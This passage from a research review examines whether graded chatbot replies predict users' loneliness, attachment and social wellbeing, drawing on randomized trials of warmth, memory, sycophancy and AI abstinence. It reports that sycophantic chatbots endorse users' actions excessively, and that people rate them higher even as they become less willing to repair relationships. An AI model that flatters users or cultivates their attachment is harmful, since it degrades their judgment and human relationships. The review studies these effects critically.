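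Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because the groups get different hints about how they should feel. Someone who has spent 15 minutes with a chatbot that only converts units has no reason to think they should feel less lonely.

The week-long experiment also included 246 people who never used the chatbot but looked at a screenshot and predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each session. They predicted an average fall of 4.4 points, while those who chatted reported an average fall of 5.9. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that people underestimate chatbots. Participants who simply reported what they expected to feel would also have produced about three quarters of the reported fall.

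Some evidence suggests that demand is not the whole explanation. In another experiment, 713 people answered questions about loneliness only after the chat. The caring chatbot's users scored 25.6 and the limited chatbot's users 36.9, a gap of 0.40 SD, so the effect did not depend on asking beforehand. Sasin also reports that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did, even though people who write about their feelings and then answer questions about loneliness can presumably guess the aim too. Still, participants always answered the loneliness questions straight after the activity. A stronger design would ask these questions the next day, in a seemingly unrelated survey.

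### Replies that users like and that do them no good

In these experiments, users' ratings of the chatbot and their loneliness improved together. But in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that ratings and outcomes moved in opposite directions. They first showed that sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) is common. Across 11 leading AI models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

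They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum, then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

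In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship (about half a point on a seven-point scale). Willingness fell more with the imagined dilemmas, by 28% and 21%. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that graded these replies by user ratings would therefore choose the model that left users less willing to repair their relationships.

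The researchers had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The non-sycophantic model disapproved of what the user had done, so some of the difference between the groups may be because criticism made people more contrite. The main outcome was what people said they would do, but the messages they wrote to the other person are somewhat closer to behaviour. In those messages, 75% of participants who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

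When they took the same side, warm, humanlike replies and neutral, machine-like ones had the same effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. A standard that scored only warmth would therefore have missed the cause of the harm.

These results are compatible with De Freitas's. Someone who is told they were right to stop speaking to a friend probably feels heard and may well feel less lonely that evening, but is also less likely to get the friend back. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure loneliness, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't ask about other relationships, so neither group could have seen both effects in the same person.

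### Do trained graders see more than users?

A grader with a good written standard might catch sycophancy that users enjoy. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The friend version more often endorsed the poster's account of events, and the therapist version more often offered another way of looking at them. Ordinary raters found the versions about equally helpful and noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters agreed on. Two automated judges agreed with the trained raters much more closely than the ordinary raters did. This supports using expert grades over user ratings, but the posters never saw the replies, so we don't know which version would have helped them.

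In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people rated an AI's empathy higher when they had chosen to talk to an AI than when they had asked for a human. Automated grading showed no difference in how empathetic the AI's replies were. If feeling heard brings relief, part of that relief depends on whether users got the listener they wanted, which no grade of the text, including an expert's, can measure.

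Two other recent experiments measured both ratings and a change in the same users. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that people who had one session with a chatbot rated it 1.16 SD more empathetic than a control group rated their app, and that the chatbot users had a sustained reduction in distress. The ratings and the outcome agree, but the control group's app only gave them a survey to fill in, so the difference in ratings is between a chatbot and a survey.

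*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying reply quality alone. Over six weeks, 13 people used three exercise coaches on WhatsApp that differed only in how much empathy they showed. Participants struggled to tell the coaches apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more with the empathetic ones. With 13 people, this could easily be chance. If the pattern held up, it would be the opposite of Cheng's result, with users giving lower ratings to the replies that did them more good.

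### Fifteen minutes by design

De Freitas and colleagues fixed every session at 15 minutes, so their experiment couldn't detect harm from longer use. In the invented example of a surrogate paradox, the harm arose because better replies led users to spend more time with the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the model they preferred, so liked replies may increase use, but nobody checked whether participants did return.

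The sessions also displaced little. Participants were paid, and for many of them the alternative to chatting with Jessie was probably another online survey. Someone who opens a companion app in the evening may be giving up a phone call to a sister. Stefano Puntoni, one of De Freitas's co-authors, raised this worry in Knowledge at Wharton, asking whether people might stop seeking out others because they were so comfortable with the chatbot. Even a short experiment could begin to test this by letting people stop when they liked, recording how long they stayed, and asking them the next day whom they had talked to.

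## Trials that randomize how the chatbot talks

Testing a response grade requires groups of people who receive measurably different replies, and enough time for their lives to change. Four trials published since 2025 come closest. They lasted between five days and four weeks, and each randomly assigned people to chatbots that talked in different ways.

### Text, voice and a more engaging voice

MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. A third of them typed, a third spoke to a neutral voice, and a third spoke to a voice designed to be engaging. Within each group, some people received a personal topic every day, some received a non-personal one, and some could talk about whatever they liked.

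According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, emotional support accounted for 43.1% of conversations among people with personal topics, 9.6% among those with a free choice, and almost none among those with non-personal topics. The engaging voice also sounded more affectionate than the neutral one. The researchers remarked that it showed emotional cues more often, but that users did not necessarily respond with more emotion of their own, according to *Does AI give you a warm inner glow*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

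In the October 2025 revision of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

Many people remember a different result, from the first version that Fang and colleagues posted in March 2025. Some stored copies still have that text. According to the companion paper by Phang and colleagues, the early analysis found that among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. However, long use of the neutral voice was associated with less contact with people. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence.

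These comparisons adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which is risky because the assigned chatbot can change how long people use it. For example, voice chat might be so easy that even casual users talk for ten minutes a day, while only the most committed users type for that long. Among people who use the chatbot for ten minutes a day, the voice group would then include more casual users. If casual users are healthier to begin with, the voice group would look healthier even if voice had no effect on wellbeing. The same problem arises when researchers adjust for a surrogate to test Prentice's fourth condition. The March results on voice and topic are best not used as current evidence.

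The null result makes a large effect of voice on loneliness over a month unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.03 SD in the invented example of a surrogate paradox. Starting scores account for about 77% of the variation in final loneliness, so by a rough calculation the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.1 SD between two of the three modes. The measured differences between voice and text were about half that size.

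Phang and colleagues report that participants as a whole were less lonely at the end of the four weeks but also socialized less. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. The results do show that one outcome can improve while the other worsens, so a grade that predicted one might not predict the other.

### Steering a model towards friendship

Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran the trial that comes closest to varying a response grade by known amounts. They aimed to vary in small steps how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, much as a drug trial compares doses.

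Relationship-seeking here means a mix of humanlike cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims to have lived through things, and behaviour that builds a bond, such as the chatbot disclosing more about itself over time and showing interest in the user. The usual way to get this behaviour is to instruct the model to be warm, but users can undo the instruction by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

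The researchers instead changed the model's internal workings. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of calculation before the next word comes out. Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply. They then searched for a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, that would make relationship-seeking replies more likely when added at one of the middle layers and relationship-avoiding replies more likely when subtracted. Adding the whole vector gave the most relationship-seeking version of the chatbot (+1), and subtracting it gave the most relationship-avoiding version (−1). They also made two versions at half strength (+0.5 and −0.5) and left one unchanged (0).

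When simulated users told the models to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool, the scores of strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while those of models that relied on written instructions moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points. In a separate study, 297 people judged the chatbot more relationship-seeking at each step along the scale, with little loss of coherence.

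The researchers also had an AI model grade the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Each unit of steering added 2.39 points. The trial's main comparison is between the two warm versions and the two cold ones, which are 1.5 units apart on average, so their grades differed by roughly 3.6 points. That gap is large compared with the trend across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, whose scores on this kind of rubric rose by about 0.95 points a year. The typical 2025 model was at about +0.28 on the steering scale.

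The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults in proportions that matched the census, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. About 400 people used each version of the chatbot, talking to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to emotional and personal topics and half to debates about UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again about a month later.

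### Liking it less and wanting it more

After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot on 100-point scales. Over the month, they rated the relationship-seeking versions an average of 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (95% interval 5.4 to 9.5) and 5.4 points more likeable, but did not rate them more helpful. They liked the moderately warm version more than any other, including the warmest.

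The advantage shrank as people got used to the chatbots. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, as people tired of the warm versions and slowly came to enjoy the cold ones more. A company that asks users to rate single conversations would therefore measure the appeal of warmth at its peak, and overestimate its appeal a month later by a factor of almost three.

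Attachment did not fade in the same way. Separation distress, the sadness that participants reported each week when conversations ended, was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Participants also felt more understood by these versions (10.3 points), relied on them slightly more (2.7 points) and were slightly more comfortable telling them personal things (2.5 points). At the end of the month, people who had used these versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher.

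Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can want something more and more while enjoying it less. In the trial, the warm versions became less appealing over the month while separation distress rose, slightly faster for the warm versions than for the cold ones. People also came to feel less understood by the chatbot, which one would not expect if a friendship were deepening.

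The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking fell. Separation distress rose in every group, mostly in the fourth and final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The question asked how sad they were that conversations were finished "this week", so many people would presumably give a higher answer then without having become more attached. The extra rise among users of the warm versions was 0.6 points a week for each unit of steering and only just significant. The average difference of 6.0 points is more reliable, because it compares randomized groups that all faced the same ending.

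### Saying goodbye

Self-reports of sadness are easy to give, so the researchers also tested whether participants would spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After all the other tasks, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately for the same pay.

Of those who had talked to the chatbot for a month, 44% chose to say goodbye. They had reported much more separation distress than those who did not (65.6 against 35.9), which is some evidence that the question about sadness measures more than politeness. Some people would say goodbye out of habit, just as they say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots. But the odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which works out to roughly 44% against 28%. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to a month or a single conversation,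 so part of this gap may come from differences between the two groups.

The goodbye test produced mixed evidence on the effect of warmth. Users of the moderately warm version were the most likely to say goodbye, in line with the questionnaires. But goodbyes were also fairly common among users of the coldest version, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. It is unclear why people said goodbye to the coldest version after a month of distant replies, but some may have hoped for a friendlier ending.

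### One person in 23

In the same trial, for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed signs of dependency. This figure, called the number needed to harm, is 1 divided by the difference in risk between the two groups, so 23 corresponds to a difference of about 4 percentage points. For people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither, the number was 11, or about 9 percentage points.

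"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. They fitted one trend line to each participant's ratings of the chatbot and another to their separation distress. The dependency group was the 23.0% of participants whose liking fell while their distress rose. Both rose for 45.2% of participants, both fell for 18.1%, and liking rose while distress fell for 13.8%.

The sorting uses only the direction of each trend. Someone whose rating fell from 80 to 75 over the month could count as dependent, while someone whose rating rose from 40 to 50 could not, although the first person still likes the chatbot far more. The warm versions started with an 11-point advantage that then shrank, so their users were bound to show more falling trends. Distress rose over the month for about two thirds of participants, so a falling rating was often enough to put a person in the group. The researchers checked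 how sensitive the results were to the size of the trends. Even so, the figure describes a pattern in two questionnaires and does not mean that one user in 23 lost sleep, friends or work.

### No change in wellbeing

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined these into an emotional health score, which mostly reflects mood and wellbeing, and a social health score, which reflects loneliness and contact with people.

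Emotional health differed by 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, and social health by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals exclude anything close to the half an SD that researchers often treat as an important change. Participants felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

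The topic mattered slightly more than warmth. After a month, people who discussed their emotions had emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who debated policy (−0.11 to −0.01). Compared with people who had only one session, those who debated policy had slightly better emotional health, while those who discussed their emotions had about the same. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. This explanation is tentative because they didn't randomize people between the one-session and month-long studies.

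Emotional topics also raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as warm replies did, and the effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of this effect is due to the questions used to measure reliance, which asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems or had acted on its advice. People who had spent the week debating UK policy had less reason to say yes. Still, if what people talk about affects reliance more than how the chatbot answers, that limits how much better-graded replies could reduce it.

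### Three weeks of agreement

Warmth is only one of the qualities that might raise or lower a reply's grade. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how much the chatbot agreed with people. They recruited a sample of 1,400 US adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them.

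The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each lasting 7 to 20 turns, about a personal matter they picked from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the list so that in each case the person was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which meant that agreement could do some harm. In ordinary use, people also ask for advice when they are right, so sycophantic replies would probably have less effect.

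All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and formatting. The sycophantic chatbot was also instructed to support the user's views. Because language models tend to agree with people even without being told to, the neutral chatbot wrote each reply and then removed any validating language in a second pass. The challenging chatbot received a hidden message, written as if from the user, asking it to point out flaws and contradictions. Automated graders and participants both confirmed that the chatbots behaved as intended.

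An earlier experiment with 391 other people compared single conversations with the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. People rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.73 SD higher for making them feel valued and 0.54 SD higher for emotional support, but no higher for useful information.

The effects on people's lives after three weeks were smaller. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and to friends and family. Users of the sycophantic chatbot favoured people over the chatbot by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than users of the neutral one did (0.19 SD). They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70, or 0.20 SD). But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group and felt no less understood by them.

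Ibrahim and colleagues think that the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic one. The narrower this gap, the less satisfied people were with their social lives. Their explanation is plausible, but the researchers asked about feeling understood and social satisfaction in the same surveys, and someone having a bad week with their friends might give low answers to both. Another possible explanation is that a chatbot that always takes your side makes the other people in your disputes look worse. The researchers tested this with 1,099 people after a single conversation and found no sign of it.

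The finding on social satisfaction is less secure than the one on advice. The trial's preregistration listed it as exploratory rather than as a main prediction. Three of the four main outcomes, including whether people felt understood by others, showed no effect. The drop in social satisfaction was also small, at 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, though it came after only 12 conversations. The sycophantic chatbot did not change general emotional wellbeing compared with the other two, which fits the null results of the four-week trials.

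Users' own ratings did not reflect these effects. Participants found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful, felt better after talking to it, and felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another version to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. If the grade were a user rating, the chatbot that left people least satisfied with their friends would get the highest grade. A written standard that penalized sycophancy would have ranked the chatbots correctly, as trained graders did in the shorter experiments.

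### Memory and personal details

Developers are also giving chatbots longer memories, which can affect how people feel about them even if each reply reads much as before. To test this, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, had 992 people spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days getting advice from a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot remembered the previous days' conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a long survey that people had filled in beforehand, and the third's had no information about them.

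People rated the chatbot with a memory 0.67 SD more personalized than the plain one, and the chatbot with a survey profile 0.79 SD more. But feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days, and the groups differed by less than a tenth of an SD on average. Self-reported disclosure did not differ either, though the researchers counted somewhat more personal details in messages to the chatbot with a memory as the days went on.

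Kirk and colleagues found much the same over four weeks. Their participants could clearly tell which chatbots had a memory, scoring those 83.6 out of 100 and the others 33.0, but memory made almost no difference to attachment or wellbeing. People even thought that relationship-seeking chatbots with no memory had remembered them. Together, the two trials are fair evidence that how warmly a chatbot talks matters more for attachment than whether it remembers the user, at least within a month. Neither provides much evidence about an assistant that has known someone for years.

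Participants in the DeepMind trial rated how comfortable they would be asking an AI, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice, before and after the study. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking humans fell in the group with the plain chatbot and the group whose chatbot had a memory, but held steady in the group whose chatbot had a survey profile. The difference between the survey group and the plain group was significant for experts (0.29 SD) and marginal for friends. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that recites users' survey answers seems more like a machine, and so competes less with people, but testing this would need a separate trial. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to talking to an AI at all.

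An unplanned comparison suggests that the wording of a chatbot's instructions can change how willing people are to follow its advice. On the first day, users of the chatbot with a memory were 0.35 SD less willing to follow its advice than users of the plain chatbot, even though it had nothing to remember yet. The two chatbots differed that day only in their instructions on how to personalize, which the researchers think may explain the result.

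### The trials side by side

The table pairs the difference in replies with the difference in outcomes for each trial.

| Trial | What the researchers varied | Difference in replies | Attachment or preference for AI | Loneliness and social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 4 weeks | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; type of topic | Emotional support in 43.1% of personal-topic conversations and 9.6% of open-ended ones | No significant effect on dependence or problematic use | No significant effect on loneliness or contact with people |
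| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | About 3.6 points on a 10-point rubric | Separation distress up 6.0 points out of 100 | Emotional health 0.00 SD, social health 0.04 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 0.73 SD more validation and 0.54 SD more emotional support, as rated by users after one conversation | Gap between AI and close people as sources of advice smaller by 0.19 SD | Social satisfaction down 0.20 SD, time with others unchanged |
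| Akbulut and colleagues, 5 days | Memory or survey profile, against neither | Rated 0.67 SD (memory) and 0.79 SD (survey) more personalized | No difference in closeness | Survey group more comfortable than plain group asking experts, by 0.29 SD |

These trials are too different to plot as four points and fit with a line, as cancer researchers do with their trials. They measured the replies in four different ways, and only two report a result on loneliness. They also define an SD differently. For closeness and comfort, Akbulut and colleagues divide by the variation left over in their statistical model, which is smaller than the normal spread between people, so their figures look larger.

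Across the trials, large changes in how a chatbot talks had little effect on wellbeing over a few weeks. The effects that did appear were on how people felt about the chatbot, or about other people compared with it.

### Would a grade against relationship-seeking work?

Suppose a company reversed the relationship-seeking rubric and gave its highest grades to replies that do not seek a relationship with the user. Judging by Kirk and colleagues' results, this grade would predict attachment fairly well across most of the range. Users of the cold versions, which would get better grades than the warm ones, were less sad when the conversations ended, felt less understood, and were less interested in AI companionship afterwards.

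The grade would fail as a surrogate at the warm end, because attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and was lower with the warmest. A company that toned its chatbot down from the warmest setting to the moderate one would gain about 1.2 points on its grade, but its users would become more attached. The researchers compare the warmest version to a robot that looks almost human and unsettles people. Commercial models may be close to the peak, since the typical model of 2025 was at +0.28 and the peak was at +0.5. For a company starting there, cooler replies should reduce attachment, while warmer ones would increase it up to the peak and then reduce it.

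The trial-level test cannot show whether grades predict changes in loneliness, because no version of the chatbot changed it much. The same problem arose in the two colorectal cancer trials of a treatment that had no average effect. Still, a gap of 3.6 grade points changed social health by at most 0.10 SD, so one point on this rubric probably changes it by less than 0.03 SD in a month.

Attachment may come first, with loneliness following months later as people drift away from their friends. People's growing interest in future AI companionship fits this reading, as does the shift in where Ibrahim and colleagues' participants wanted to take their problems. But those participants spent no less time with other people, and the warm chatbots in the UK trial became less appealing each week. Sadness when the conversations end may therefore be as harmless as sadness at the end of a good television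 series. Grading warm replies lower would then make the chatbot slightly less pleasant and remove a small lift in mood after each conversation, without protecting anyone.

The trials can't settle this, but they do affect what a company can reasonably claim. It can say that a chatbot with a better grade on relationship-seeking will probably leave its users less attached after a month, provided the chatbot wasn't extremely warm to begin with. It doesn't have the evidence to say that those users will also be less lonely.

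### Nobody has varied only the reliance grade

None of these trials graded replies against a standard like OpenAI's for emotional reliance and then varied only that grade. Fang and colleagues changed the voice and the topic, Ibrahim and colleagues changed how much the chatbot agreed with users, and Akbulut and colleagues changed the information the chatbot had.

The steering trial comes closest, since it had both a written rubric and a controlled change in the replies. But the rubric describes a personality and doesn't assess whether the reply handled a lonely user well. Steering also changed other qualities, including sycophancy. On a standard test, the model gave sycophantic answers 36.9% of the time when steered strongly towards coldness and 88.6% when steered strongly towards warmth. Those settings were slightly outside the range that participants used, but sycophancy rose steadily with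 warmth, so some of the extra attachment may have come from flattery.

A cold reply is also not necessarily a good one under OpenAI's standard. OpenAI's sample answer to the user who prefers AIs to people is friendly, and it might well score near the middle of the relationship-seeking rubric, where attachment was highest. We can't tell from the trials whether the answer's words in favour of other people would have made a difference, because no chatbot version in them was designed to encourage users to see their friends.

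The exercise-coach trial by Li and colleagues also varied a single quality of the replies, their empathy. But 18 participants did not complete the six weeks, and the trial's outcome was step count.

The steering trial's five versions also came from one vector applied to one model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which was far behind the best systems even in 2025. In medical terms, the trial tested one drug at five doses. Like the ovarian cancer analysis, it is therefore weak evidence about any other treatment, including other ways of making a chatbot less relationship-seeking. For example, a model trained to change the subject whenever a user mentions loneliness might get the same score as a cold one but leave people feeling much worse.

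Most of the trials also fixed how long people talked. Participants had five to ten minutes a day in the UK, up to 20 turns in the American trial of sycophancy, and 15 to 20 minutes with DeepMind's chatbots. This makes the groups easier to compare, but it hides any harm that comes from longer use, as did the fixed sessions in De Freitas's experiments.

Only the MIT and OpenAI trial set a minimum, five minutes a day, and let people continue for as long as they liked. Fang and colleagues report that participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes on all four measures, whichever version they had, and that those who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive were more dependent on it. The trial did not randomize this extra time, so it may not have caused the worse outcomes. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have turned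 to ChatGPT every evening and been lonelier at the end of the month because of the breakup.

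## Trials that randomize whether people use a chatbot

Most trials that vary how a chatbot talks give everyone a chatbot, so they can't show whether people would have been better off without one. This matters for response grades because better replies may lead people to use a chatbot more, and the extra use caused all the harm in the invented example of a surrogate paradox. Four randomized trials from 2025 and 2026 measured the effect of use by having people start or stop talking to a chatbot, but none varied the quality of the replies.

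### A month of personal conversations

In a survey by the French research centre CRÉDOC, 40% of people who used AI for emotional purposes said they often or always felt lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else. But lonely people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Fréget, Reshef and Senik tested whether the conversations themselves change how lonely people are in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). They studied 12,365 French adults (Osmonbekov, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026).

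The researchers asked half of the participants to have at least one brief conversation about their personal life with any AI tool they liked, every day for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual and noted each day whether they had discussed personal matters with an AI. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they don't know how good the replies were.

The people assigned to talk to an AI felt lonelier, more depressed, and less satisfied with their lives at the end of the month, and they ate more dinners alone. The dinner result is perhaps the most convincing, because people could count their dinners.

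The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which may be tiny. The trial's analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), assumed that 8,000 people would finish, which would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. With that many people, any difference above about 0.04 SD would be statistically significant, so the average person may not have noticed becoming lonelier. The comparison also includes people who ignored the instruction, so the effect on those who did talk to an AI every day was probably larger.

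The trial's French *Questionnaire* asks people who had personal conversations with an AI to rate how pleasant these were from 0 to 10, but not to compare them with talking to a person. It therefore doesn't support Osmonbekov's statement in *Fortune* that participants thought their AI conversations went better than they would have with a human. It does allow a comparison that Osmonbekov also reports, that the people assigned to talk to an AI enjoyed the conversations and rated them as more pleasant than the control group did. If that is right, a company that graded the conversations by user ratings would have seen good scores while its users became lonelier. Cheng and colleagues found a similar split with sycophantic replies.

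The plan's opposing predictions were that talking to an AI might help people put their worries into words and strengthen their relationships, or that it might replace human company and encourage them to dwell on problems. The results fit the pessimistic predictions. Fréget suggested to *Fortune* that some conversations may reinforce grievances and leave people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone.

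The instruction itself could also have caused some of this effect, regardless of the AI. Writing about worries in a diary every evening might make people feel worse too, and the control group had no equivalent task. Participants also did not choose to confide in an AI, and people rate its support lower when they would have preferred a human.

### A supportive chatbot or a random classmate

In the trial that UBC Psychology described, Ruo-Ning Li's team at the University of British Columbia tested Sam, a chatbot designed to reply well. The team drew on decades of research into what makes a good friend, and built Sam to acknowledge and validate students' emotions, encourage them when something good happened, and ask follow-up questions. Sam remembered earlier conversations. It ran on GPT-4o mini, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

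The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text Sam every day for two weeks, text another first-semester student they didn't know, or write one sentence a day about their day. Students sent Sam and their human partners about the same number of messages, eight to ten a day.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a classmate and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, which texted Sam or kept a journal. But students who texted Sam reported less negative mood than those who kept the journal, which is consistent with the short-lived relief in De Freitas's experiments.

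In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li told Stephanie Hepburn that the team had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations. The model scored Sam substantially higher than the human partners on empathy and engagement. A company using this score as a surrogate for loneliness would have wrongly chosen Sam over the classmates.

This doesn't show that good replies are useless, because the trial had no unsupportive version of Sam, and a worse chatbot might have left students lonelier. An empathy score could also be a fair guide for choosing between two chatbots but a bad one for choosing between a chatbot and a person. Sam's instructions were to be a supportive friend, and it might not have scored well on OpenAI's emotional reliance standard, which favours replies that support users' other relationships.

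The researchers suspect that people become less lonely partly by giving support, and students expressed much less empathy to the chatbot Sam than to a classmate. If the researchers are right, grading only the chatbot's replies won't measure this part of the effect.

A classmate can also invite a student to do something together. About a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details, and when the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of Sam's users. Petrova notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026) that the pairs had an advantage because they met briefly in person before texting, and that most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with.

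The trial was also small. If its three groups were about equal in size and loneliness was as stable as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.2 SD or more. Sam could therefore have made students slightly more or less lonely than the journal did without the trial detecting it.

### Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and both groups did their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week.

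Among the 155 people who finished (78 in one group and 77 in the other), the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health (18 questions about people's relationships and sense of belonging). But with so few people and no adjustment for starting scores, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 SD, which is far larger than any effect on loneliness in the four-week trials of how chatbots talk.

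The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. Participants rated statements such as "I want or need company right now" from 1 to 5. After a week, Replika users averaged 1.95 and word game players 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but gone by the end. This could be a good sign, since wanting company might lead someone to call a friend, but it could equally mean that talking to Replika left people with a need that it didn't meet. The social health scores give no evidence that participants acted on this desire.

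People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had improved their relationships with family and friends, but seeing it as humanlike did not predict their scores on the social health scale. A company that asked users whether its chatbot had helped their social lives could therefore get encouraging answers, mostly from those who saw it as most humanlike, even if their social health had not measurably improved.

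### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of having people stop using AI. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Zhao says that many earlier experiments had studied people taking up AI, while her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use. Researchers have long used the same design to study social media.

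The trial recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers paid 306 of them $80 each to give up AI assistants for 14 days, and paid the other 319 people $5.71 each to give them up for one day. The one-day break made it harder for people to guess which result the researchers expected. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Of those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

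Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The p-value was 0.03, which implies a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the effect could be close to zero. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt they had more social support (0.10 SD). According to the abstract, they spent more time socializing. The average increase in socializing time over the two weeks was not statistically significant, but the gap between the groups widened significantly as the days passed.

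The break had no significant effect on people's emotional state or general wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues also found no change in general wellbeing over a similar period.

Two weeks after the break ended, the people who had taken it were still 0.16 SD less lonely than those who had not. They reported using AI less, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. Perhaps they had got back into the habit of asking people for things. The lasting gap could also be partly due to differences in who was still answering the surveys.

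OpenAI funded the payments to participants through a grant. Zhao and colleagues say the company had no role in the design or analysis, and it is unlikely to have wanted this result.

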